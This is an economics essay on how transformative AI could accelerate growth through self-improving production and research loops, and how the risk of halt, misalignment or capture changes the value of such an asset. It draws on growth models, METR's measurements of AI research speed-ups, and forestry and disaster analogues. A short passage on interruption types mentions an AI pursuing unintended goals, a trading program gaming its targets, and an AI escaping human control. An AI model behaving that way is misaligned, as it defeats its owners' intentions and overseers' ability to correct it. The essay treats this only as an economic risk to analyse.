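# Economic growth from transformative AI and the risk of catastrophic interruption

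## Background: growth, discounting and the risk of loss

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all economically valuable work, and so can replace human labour in production and research. Economists mostly model it with ordinary growth theory, and in some of their models growth speeds up well beyond anything on record. They also write about what could cut the benefits short. An AI system may stop, it may pursue goals its makers did not intend, or a person, firm or state may seize control of it and keep the returns. An interruption is an event that ends, suspends or diverts the stream of benefits from an asset in any of these ways.

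How much extra growth would justify a given risk of interruption, and how does that risk change the comparison between AI and other investments? The answers may differ for a private investor, who can lose one asset and keep the rest, and a society, which might lose everything at once.

### Growth at a constant rate

An economy that starts at size x and grows at a constant rate g, compounded continuously, reaches size x·e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. It doubles in 0.693/g years, which is about 35 years at 2 percent a year, 7 years at 10 percent and a little over 2 years at 30 percent. Compounding once a year gives slightly longer doubling times. Over forty years, income multiplies by 2.2 at 2 percent and by 55 at 10 percent. In explosive growth, by contrast, the growth rate itself keeps rising. The limiting case in the models is a singularity, where output or consumption becomes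 infinite in finite time.

One source of growth is capital, the machines, buildings and other produced goods used to make output. People build it up by consuming less than they produce and investing the difference. Capital also wears out, and economists call the yearly loss depreciation. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a capital stock of 300, saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital annually. It invests 20, loses 15 and ends the year with 305. But the number of workers stays the same, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If output rises with the cube root of capital, a common textbook choice, the economy grows slowly until it has a capital stock of about 462 and an output of about 115. Growth then stops, because the 23 it saves each year only replaces the 23 it loses to depreciation. If machines could build and run more machines without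 workers, the shortage of workers would no longer limit growth in this way.

Saving alone therefore can't explain why income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whose papers supply much of the theory on AI and growth, gave the standard explanation in *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 San Francisco Fed talk. Only one person at a time can use a laptop, so equipping a million workers takes a million laptops, but a single new idea can make all of them more productive. This is why living standards in the long run depend on the stock of ideas. Ideas come from people looking for them, so long-run growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of people looking.

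American growth has been oddly steady. Electricity, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and none shifted the trend. Jones argues that ideas get harder to find, and that each great invention may have done no more than keep growth from slowing. He uses computers as an example in a journal article that the Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises. A desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

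Growth of 2 percent a year may not last. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argued that American growth ran above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because people stayed in school longer, the economy used talent better, and a growing share of effort went into research. These trends cannot continue forever. Freeman and Groom (2026), in their independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the Treasury, advised the British government to lower its assumed growth in consumption per person from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, roughly the average of the last fifty years. So 2 percent is a fair, perhaps generous, baseline for a rich country without transformative AI.

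### Present value and the discount rate

Most people would rather have a benefit now than the same benefit later. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which they reduce the value of a future benefit to reflect this preference. The present value of a benefit B that arrives in t years is B/(1 + r)^t. At a rate of 3.5 percent, £100 due in 20 years has a present value of about £50, and £100 due in 40 years about £25. At 3 percent, the present values are about £55 and £31. The effect of this half-point difference is small over one year but grows with the length of the delay.

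Where does such a rate come from? HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which sets out how British officials should compare costs and benefits over time, built its 3.5 percent from separate parts:

- 0.5 percent for impatience
- 1 percent for catastrophic and other unpredictable risks
- 2 percent because people will probably be richer later, and an extra pound means less to a richer person

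The government has since lowered the headline rate to 3 percent, as the University of York (2026) announced, following Freeman and Groom's review.

The last part of that sum makes transformative AI hard to value. It equals expected growth multiplied by a number for how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer (1, in the Treasury's calculation). If expected growth is 10 percent instead of 2, the discount rate rises from 3.5 percent to 11.5, and £100 in 20 years is worth about £11 today. A boom therefore makes future output larger but each unit of it less valuable. Freeman and Groom recommend that, for the largest transformational projects, the Treasury estimate the effect on people's welfare directly instead of relying on a standard discount rate, partly because such projects may change the economy's growth rate.

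### Hazard rates and survival

The 1 percent allowance for catastrophe loosely resembles a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Freeman and Groom point out that the allowance mixed extinction, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They would keep the 1 percent but justify it as a premium for risks that move with the whole economy.

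With a constant hazard rate h, the survival probability, the chance that the event has not happened by year t, is e^(−ht). A hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years gives a survival probability of e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent, and so about a 33 percent chance of disaster. Adding the annual rates gives 40 percent, which is too high because a disaster can happen in year 30 only if none happened in the first 29. At 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving 40 years falls to about 45 percent.

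Jones (2023) used these numbers in *The A.I. Dilemma* for the yearly risk that running an advanced AI ends humanity, and he says he made them up to illustrate the trade-off. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6 over the coming century. That is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.18 percent a year, so Jones's lower figure is more than five times as high. But his hazard applies only while the AI runs, which could be much less than a century.

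Whether a hazard shrinks over time can matter as much as its size today. Any constant hazard, however small, brings the probability of survival toward zero in the long run. If the hazard instead starts at 1 percent a year and shrinks by 5 percent a year, the yearly risks add up to about 0.2 over all future time, and the chance of the disaster never happening settles at about 82 percent.

A risk of loss lowers an asset's present value much as a higher discount rate does, and this is the starting point for valuing an AI system that might fail.

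### Utility and the value of a year of life

Weighing extra income against a risk of death requires a common unit. Economists use utility, a number for how good a level of consumption is for the person who has it. The usual formula assumes constant relative risk aversion, with a parameter gamma (γ) for how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

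Here c is consumption and ū is a constant. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them at γ = 1 and a quarter as much at γ = 2.

When γ exceeds 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so the term containing c shrinks towards zero as consumption rises. At γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. Utility is therefore bounded, meaning that it never exceeds ū however rich people get. Log utility has no upper bound, but it rises slowly, since every doubling of consumption adds 0.69.

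The constant ū also allows being alive to have a higher utility than being dead. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and with gamma above 1 and no constant, the utility of being alive would always be negative. Evidence on what people will give up to stay alive has to determine how far above zero it is.

That evidence is the value of a statistical life, which economists usually derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $10,000 each to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, a thousand of them together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This is not the price of a particular person's life, or a sum for which anyone would sell their own. Jones takes about $10 million as typical of American policy. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a higher figure,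 $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012.

Jones divides the $10 million value of a life by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. He takes average consumption to be around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The ratio is still about six with other inputs. The Transportation Department's $14.2 million gives $355,000 per year of life, and Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, puts consumption per person at $56,000 in 2023.

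That ratio determines the constant and shows where the ceiling is. The figures below come from the formula, with today's consumption set to 1 and the value of a year of life today set to 6.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 1.25 | Utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 6.98 |
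| Infinite | no limit | 10.0 | 7.0 |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption gives only a sixth more utility than an average American life today. A person with that utility function would gain little from a boom compared with what they would lose by dying. Much of the disagreement about risky growth comes from different assumptions about γ.

Estimates of gamma fall on both sides of 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values from 0.7 to 2, a range that they say comfortably covers the empirical estimates. HM Treasury has used 1, and Freeman and Groom, who think 1 to 1.5 most likely for Britain, recommend 1.25. The difference between 1 and 1.25 matters little in a road appraisal, but here it determines whether utility has a ceiling, although at 1.25 the ceiling is very high. Growiec and Prettner also caution that the formula uses gamma to represent both a person's willingness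 to shift consumption between years and humanity's willingness to accept a risk of extinction, and that there is no strong reason why these should match. The same caveat applies to most of this literature.

### Halt, misalignment and capture

The hazard rate represents every interruption the same way, as a date on which the benefits stop. In practice, it also matters who loses, what survives and whether anyone can undo the damage.

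In a halt, an AI system stops working or someone shuts it down, temporarily or permanently. A regulator may order the shutdown, or the owner may withdraw the system after an accident. The owner and users lose its output while it is down. The people, the factories and the knowledge of how to build the system survive, so a halt can usually be reversed after a delay. It can become permanent if a ban stays in place or the people who know how to run the system gradually leave.

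Misalignment means that the system pursues goals different from those its makers or users intended, which can happen without malice. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh describes the danger as a divergent objective combined with enough competence and autonomy that correction comes too late. The harm varies enormously. A trading program that games its targets costs its owner money until somebody notices and retrains it. In the worst case everyone loses, including the owners, and the machines might go on producing with no human left to benefit or to repair anything.

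Capture changes who controls the system or takes the returns, while the machines keep running and output stays intact. If a government nationalises an AI company without compensation, the shareholders lose everything, but the country's output may not fall and its citizens might even gain. If a small group takes control, nearly everyone else may lose. Courts, elections or competitors can reverse an ordinary seizure. Leigh worries about a firm or state so far ahead that competition, political correction and international negotiation all stop working. Capture could then last indefinitely.

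Some dangers do not fit neatly into any of the three. In the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) distinguishes an AI that escapes human control from bad actors who use a working AI to do harm, for example by designing a lethal virus. A paying customer who does this has not captured anything, and the system has done what its user asked. Economists can still include this risk in the same hazard of extinction in growth models.

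How an investor or a government should count a loss also depends on what survives it. Diversification helps in an asset-specific loss, where one investment fails and others keep their value, but not in an economy-wide loss, where all investments fail together or their owners die. Leigh similarly distinguishes disasters, after which output falls and then recovers, from extinction. His formula for social welfare multiplies each future year's utility by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Freeman and Groom advise against using ordinary discounting for irreversible outcomes such as extinction or lock-in. They prefer real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open.

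## How an AI system becomes an asset that reproduces itself

An asset compounds when its output can make more of the same asset, so that its stock grows in proportion to its size. A herd of cattle compounds until it runs out of pasture, but a laptop doesn't, because people and factories have to make the next one. An AI system could compound through two loops, which may run at the same time. In the production loop, machines take over building machines. In the research loop, AI takes over improving AI, and each improved version does more of that work for the same cost.

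### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) reviews the growth literature, starting from the shortage of workers that stopped growth in the background example. Capital and labour are complements today, so a firm with many machines and few workers gains little from one more machine. Labour is the bottleneck, and growth has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive.

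Suppose instead that machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest case output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B what one machine and one worker make in a year. If output is counted in machines, A is the number of new machines that a machine can build annually. When people save a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows at a rate that approaches sA − d. Neither workers nor new technology appear in that expression. In the background example, capital stopped growing at 462 because each extra machine added less than the last. Here the thousandth machine adds as much as the first.

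How fast the economy grows depends on A. In the background example, a capital stock of 300 produced 100 a year, so each unit of capital, with workers' help, produced a third of a unit a year. If A were a third, the economy would grow at 1.7 percent a year with the same 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, no faster than America already grows. If a machine could build one copy of itself a year (A = 1), growth would be 15 percent and the stock would double in under five years. At four copies a year (A = 4), growth would be 75 percent.

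The interest rate in this economy equals A minus depreciation, because nobody would lend for less than they could earn by owning a machine. Investors who expected such an economy would therefore expect very high real interest rates.

Wages stay at B while the rest of the economy grows. If machines and workers each initially produce half of output, a machine can copy itself once a year, and saving and depreciation are as before, then after ten years output is five times as large and labour's share has fallen from 50 percent to 10 percent. After twenty years labour's share is 2 percent, and the machines' owners receive the other 98 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly along with output, although labour's share still falls towards zero.

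Growth at a constant 15 percent is rapid but not explosive. It becomes explosive if the machines also improve. If A starts at 1 and rises by 5 percent a year, the growth rate is 15 percent at first, 35 percent after 14 years and 75 percent after 28. Trammell and Korinek find that as people get richer, they would not cut their saving fast enough to prevent this, unless their willingness to postpone consumption eventually collapses as consumption rises.

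The production loop doesn't need a sudden breakthrough, because rising wages can make even an expensive robot worth building. In one model that Trammell and Korinek review, robots become profitable once capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the price of a robot that replaces one worker, where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, a million-dollar robot becomes profitable once there is $500,000 of capital per worker. Robots also don't have to be good at everything. If they can replace people in making machines but not in making consumer goods, capital can still grow at 15 percent. If labour also keeps a constant two-thirds share of the consumer sector's income, consumption grows at 5 percent.

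### Land, energy and other fixed factors

A herd needs pasture, and machines need land, energy and minerals. Suppose these resources earn a constant share of income, 5 percent, which Trammell and Korinek give as an upper limit on today's figure. Doubling the machines now raises output by about 93 percent instead of 100, so capital has slightly diminishing returns and can't grow forever on its own. In the long run output grows at the rate

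g_Y = g_A / (1 − capital share)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. The reason is that output growth equals g_A plus capital's share times the growth of capital, and capital grows as fast as output.

Today capital's share is about a third, which implies output growth of 1.5 times g_A. If machines did all the work and only land remained scarce, capital's share would be 95 percent and output would grow at 20 times g_A. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would then grow by 20 percent a year instead of 1.5. Even without any new technology, with one copy per machine per year at the start and the same saving and depreciation as before, the stock would multiply about a trillion times before it stopped growing.

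This assumes that the resource share stays at 5 percent. If machines can't substitute for some essential resource, its owners take a rising share of income, and the supply of that resource eventually limits output, however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off, since humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth. But they also note that other inputs are estimated to replace energy much less easily over short periods than over long ones. An economy that doubled every few years would have little time to adjust, so energy might limit growth earlier in a boom than a 5 percent share suggests.

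### Software that improves itself

The research loop can run without new machines. A better algorithm works on every existing chip, so it adds to the supply of AI work at almost no cost.

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given chip. Suppose that AI does all the research on software, using a fixed number of chips. Research effort is then proportional to S, and with suitable units

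dS/dt = S^(1−β).

The growth rate of software, S, is S^(−β), so growth slows as software improves if β is positive and speeds up if β is negative. β measures how much harder further progress becomes, after allowing for the extra research effort that better software supplies. In the table, S starts at 1, and one unit of time is how long software would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its initial growth rate.

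| Time | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

When β is positive, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls over time. When β is zero, software grows exponentially, and when β is negative, it reaches infinity at a finite time, 1/|β|.

Estimating β requires measuring how fast ideas get harder to find. If technology improves by 1 percent, research effort has to rise by some percentage, q, to keep progress at the same speed. Software that does its own research supplies 1 percent more effort for every 1 percent of improvement, so β = q − 1. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of q of about 3, so automating research in general would not produce an explosion by itself. In their model, if AI does all research but production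 still needs people, long-run growth is half the rate of population growth, up from a third.

The estimates for computing are far more favourable. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, which puts q near 0.2. The computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, so software efficiency has doubled each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. That puts q for software somewhat below 1.

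### How much automation is enough

Full automation of software research is a demanding condition. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if AI does only part of the work, but in several fields at once. Better chips speed up software research, better software speeds up chip research, and both raise output, which pays for more research and more machines. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

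A simplified version of the model reproduces their thresholds. Let M be the total work that machines can do, which is software efficiency times chip quality times the number of machines. AI does a share f of the research in each field, and a constant number of people do the rest. A 1 percent rise in M then raises research effort in each field by f percent, which eventually raises the field's technology by f/q percent. Growth explodes if a 1 percent rise in M leads to further rises in M totaling more than 1 percent.

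Davidson and colleagues set q at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. If AI works only on software, the further rise is f/1 percent. Even with f at 100 percent, this is exactly 1, as in the β = 0 column of the table. At that point, growth would explode if q were slightly smaller and slow if q were slightly larger. If AI works on both software and hardware research, the further rises add up to f/1 + f/0.2 = 6f, which exceeds 1 once f is above 17 percent.

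Automation throughout the economy adds two more terms. First, general research becomes more productive by f/3.1, or 0.32f. Part of the extra output goes into new capital, which multiplies the effect by 1.5 if ordinary capital earns a third of income, giving 0.48f. Second, AI does a share f of the labour in producing goods, which adds another f after the same multiplication. These bring the total to about 7.5f, so 13 percent automation is enough.

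These sums also show why the software knife-edge matters less than it seems to. In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere. Software contributes 1 to the feedback and the rest contributes about 0.3, which puts the total well above the threshold, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The equations no longer describe anything real once output becomes infinite, but the simulation gives a rough idea of how soon growth could become extreme if its parameters are right.

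The thresholds depend heavily on the estimate for chips, because hardware contributes 5 of the 7.5. Trammell and Korinek warn that this estimate assumes chip research got no help from progress in other industries. If q for hardware were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automating software and hardware research together would rise from 17 percent to 29. The software figure is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that relaxing the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change some of them nearly tenfold. Much of the progress may also have come from better training data, and it is unclear whether more AI researchers would improve data as quickly as algorithms.

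### Tasks that machines cannot yet do

The threshold arithmetic also assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work fairly easily. If it can't, 13 percent automation achieves very little. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) sets out the case that it can't, because making a product or a discovery takes many complementary tasks, and the slowest essential task holds back the rest.

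For example, suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means that tasks are poor replacements for each other. If machines can do half of the tasks, and the economy has one unit of machines and one of workers, output is 2. An unlimited number of free machines would raise output only to 4, because workers would still have to do the other half of the tasks. Each halving of the share of tasks that need people would then quadruple this maximum output.

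In this model, growth comes from automating more tasks, and adding machines to tasks already automated soon stops helping. If machines take over a constant 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at 2 percent. This fits America's steady growth better than a threshold does. Computers illustrate the mechanism. Jones reports from unfinished work with Chris Tonetti that computers are everywhere, yet income from them is only a few percent of GDP because their prices fell so quickly.

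Davidson and colleagues reply that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In Jones's own model, too, growth rises if AI increases the fraction of human tasks that machines take over each year, and an explosion is possible if machines come to do every research task. Trammell and Korinek add that new jobs can't keep people ahead indefinitely, since humans have a finite set of abilities and a machine that matches all of them can do the new jobs too. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long the last few tasks will take to automate. Jones expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, but over something like thirty years instead of five.

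### Too many researchers at once

Most growth models of automated research, including the equation for S above, assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one change before designing the next. In AI research, too, some steps of a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work.

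Trammell therefore adds a second input, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together, and assumes that the scarcer input limits the pace of research. If this technology improves as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the result doesn't change. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

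Nobody knows which case applies. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their results without years of training, so the switch from people to machines may bring a large one-time gain. They also tend to share biases, which reduces the value of having many of them. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he argues that we can't predict when from past growth rates. He suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see at what size extra agents stop helping.

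### Easy gains and hard ones

A further doubt concerns which discoveries AI can make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, who both work at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples only up to a certain height. Let λ be the share of apples within its reach, x_H and x_A the spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the speed at which each finds apples. Then

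apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H).

If λ is 0.4, agents alone can pick at most 40 percent of the apples, regardless of spending. A new AI model clears the low branches quickly and progress jumps. People then go on picking the high apples at their old proportional rate, so the lasting acceleration in the other growth models doesn't appear until an AI model can reach higher branches.

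The research loop can still sustain itself in this model. Discoveries make the next AI system more capable, and the loop continues if that added capability brings enough new discoveries within reach. If capability is measured by the length of task an agent can handle, each doubling has to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

Evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected in early 2026 suggested that AI agents were finding the easier improvements. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, human entrants devised a new training method that cut the time by 21 percent, while the AI-assisted entries that Cunningham and Shetty examined saved about 1 percent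 each. They estimated that an agent's work on such problems was worth between a week and a month of expert labour, and that running the agent twice did not double that value.

AI systems have become more capable since then. In tests that METR published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. No one has yet measured how quickly the easy discoveries run out as agents become more capable.

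### Evidence on AI speeding up AI research

The most direct measurement comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this.

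METR roughly estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which notes that the figure is uncertain. If that is right, progress without AI would be running at perhaps 1.2 times the old rate.

This is good evidence that better AI now speeds up AI research, which is the first step in the research loop. It is much weaker evidence of an explosion, which would require each improvement to speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns. A one-year average can't show whether research speed has doubled for good or is still climbing, and the apple-picking model also begins with a jump. The Indian Express does report that AI's contribution grew over the period, as it would if speed were still climbing. But people still direct the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development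 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who takes METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The figures also suggest bottlenecks. In informal polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Still, complementary tasks would produce a gap of that size. If half of the steps in a process become 12 times faster and the others don't speed up, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

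Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the gain from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that code was as good and as concise as before, every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. The estimate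 also depends on unreleased models. The commentator Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the research loop) that the public models alone could be read as showing one step change and otherwise steady progress.

METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on largely software-related tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise in a year. Trammell and Korinek, writing in 2025, cited a doubling time of seven months. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a shorter one means that growth has sped up. The research loop would produce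 this, but spending and training methods changed as well. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. This acceleration coincided with a shift in how developers trained and ran models, so feedback from AI to AI research is not needed to explain it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

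However, AI may not handle tasks as long in everyday work as it does on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work, and that the gap with the forecasts is widening. METR's own tests also found a weakness in judgement. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good experiment is one of the research tasks that people would have to hand over before the loop could run without them.

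None of these measurements covers the production loop, which needs machines that can build factories, chips and robots. Trammell and Korinek looked for signs of it in American data up to 2025 and found that capital and labour were still complements and growth was not accelerating. They also found little sign in the supply chains for robots and computers that capital was driving its own growth. They caution that such data would give little warning of an explosion that started in research, because most of the early change would happen inside software.

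## How interruption risk changes the value of a compounding asset

An AI system that helps build and improve its successors gives its owner a growing income. Much of such an asset's present value comes from payments decades away, and a permanent interruption would cancel every payment after it.

### The value of a growing income that may stop

Let the asset pay D a year now, and let the payment grow at rate g. The owner discounts future money at rate r, and there is a constant hazard h that the asset stops paying for good. The payment due in t years is D·e^(gt). The discount factor is e^(−rt), and the chance that the asset still exists by then is e^(−ht). Multiplying the three and adding up over all future time gives

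value = D / (r + h − g),

as long as r + h is greater than g. The hazard works exactly like an increase in the discount rate.

With a discount rate r of 8 percent, income growth g of 5 percent and no hazard, the asset is worth 33 times its yearly income. A hazard h of 2 percent a year cuts that to 20 times. If the income grows at 7 percent instead, the same hazard cuts the value from 100 times income to 33 times. The share of value that a hazard removes is h/(r + h − g), so it rises with the growth rate.

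| Growth of income | Value with no hazard (years of income) | Value with a 2 percent hazard | Share of value lost | Share of no-hazard value from payments after year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 12.5 | 10 | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| 3 percent | 20 | 14 | 29 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 percent | 33 | 20 | 40 percent | 22 percent |
| 7 percent | 100 | 33 | 67 percent | 61 percent |

The last column shows the reason for the pattern. At 7 percent growth, most of the value lies more than fifty years ahead, and an asset with a 2 percent hazard has only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long.

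That comparison holds the discount rate fixed, but the effect of interruption risk depends on the gap between r and g. In the economy of self-copying machines described earlier, output grew at 15 percent a year and the interest rate was 95 percent. An income growing at 15 percent in that economy would be worth only 1.25 times its yearly amount, and a 2 percent hazard would reduce that value by about 2 percent. Interruption risk lowers an asset's value most when the asset grows much faster than the economy around it, so that its growth rate gets close to an ordinary interest rate.

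Since h and g enter the formula only through their difference, cutting hazard by one percentage point raises the asset's value as much as adding a point of growth. Either change raises the value from 20 times income to 25 times. This holds for a risk-neutral owner, who cares only about the expected amount of money. Such an owner would also accept a redesign that added three points of growth and two points of hazard, because the value would again rise to 25 times income. But the chance of losing everything within twenty years would rise from 33 percent to 55 percent. Someone whose utility has a ceiling would be much less willing to accept the redesign if their own life depended on the asset.

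### Forests, fires and pollution

The idea that a risk of destruction acts like a higher discount rate is much older than the economics of AI. Since 1849, foresters have had a formula for the best age to cut a stand of trees. Reed (1984), in *The effects of the risk of fire on the optimal rotation*, extended the formula to include fires that strike at random at a constant average rate and destroy the whole stand. The owner should then choose the cutting age as if the discount rate were higher by the yearly chance of fire.

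Suppose the timber's value rises with the square of its age, so that its growth rate at age t is 2/t a year, and leave out the value of replanting. The owner should wait as long as the timber's value grows faster than the money from selling it would. At a 4 percent discount rate, the best age to cut is 50 years. A 1 percent yearly risk of fire raises the required growth rate to 5 percent and lowers the best age to 40.

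A landowner who can replant for free loses less than the higher discount rate suggests, because fire burns the trees but leaves the land. In this model, the bare land is worth (r + h)/r times the value found by discounting at r + h, which is 25 percent more with these numbers. An AI company whose system fails but whose chips and staff remain is in a similar position.

*Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) studies dangers that depend on what people do. In one model, a society mines a resource without knowing how much there is, and its utility drops to zero forever when the resource runs out. Cropper multiplies each year's utility by the probability that the resource has lasted until then, which acts as an additional discount on the future. But mining more slowly also lowers the danger. If the society knew the size of the stock, it would mine less each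 year than the year before. Because it doesn't know, it has a reason to hold back at first, and its best plan may even be to mine more each year.

The owner therefore has reason to hurry when the hazard is beyond their influence, as with the forest, and reason for restraint when it grows with their own activity. In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) later studied an irreversible collapse of the second, avoidable kind, where the risk stays the same or rises as pollution builds up. The formula D/(r + h − g) treats h as fixed, so it suits a fire better than an accident whose probability depends on how an AI company behaves.

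### Stops that end

The formula also assumes that the asset never pays again after an interruption. If it instead freezes for two years, starting now, and then resumes where it left off, the owner receives the same payments two years late. At r = 8 percent, this delay reduces the asset's value by 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15 percent. If the asset keeps growing while payments stop, as when a company keeps improving a system it is not allowed to sell, the owner loses only the first two years of payments. With growth of 5 percent, that loss is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6 percent of the value.

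The equivalent hazard of total loss for a temporary stop is its yearly probability times the share of the asset's value lost. For a 2 percent yearly chance of a two-year freeze, that hazard is about 0.3 percent. This lowers the asset's value from 33 times income to 30, while the same chance of a permanent stop lowers it to 20. Treating every shutdown as permanent would greatly overstate the loss from interruptions.

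### Losses that are partial

Many interruptions destroy part of an asset and leave the rest to grow from a lower level. Economists have studied such losses most closely for whole economies, using rare-disaster models. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) counted 60 falls of 15 percent or more in income per person across 35 countries over a hundred years, excluding slumps that followed wartime booms. That is a chance of about 1.7 percent a year for each country. Most of the falls came with the world wars or the Great Depression. They ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent.

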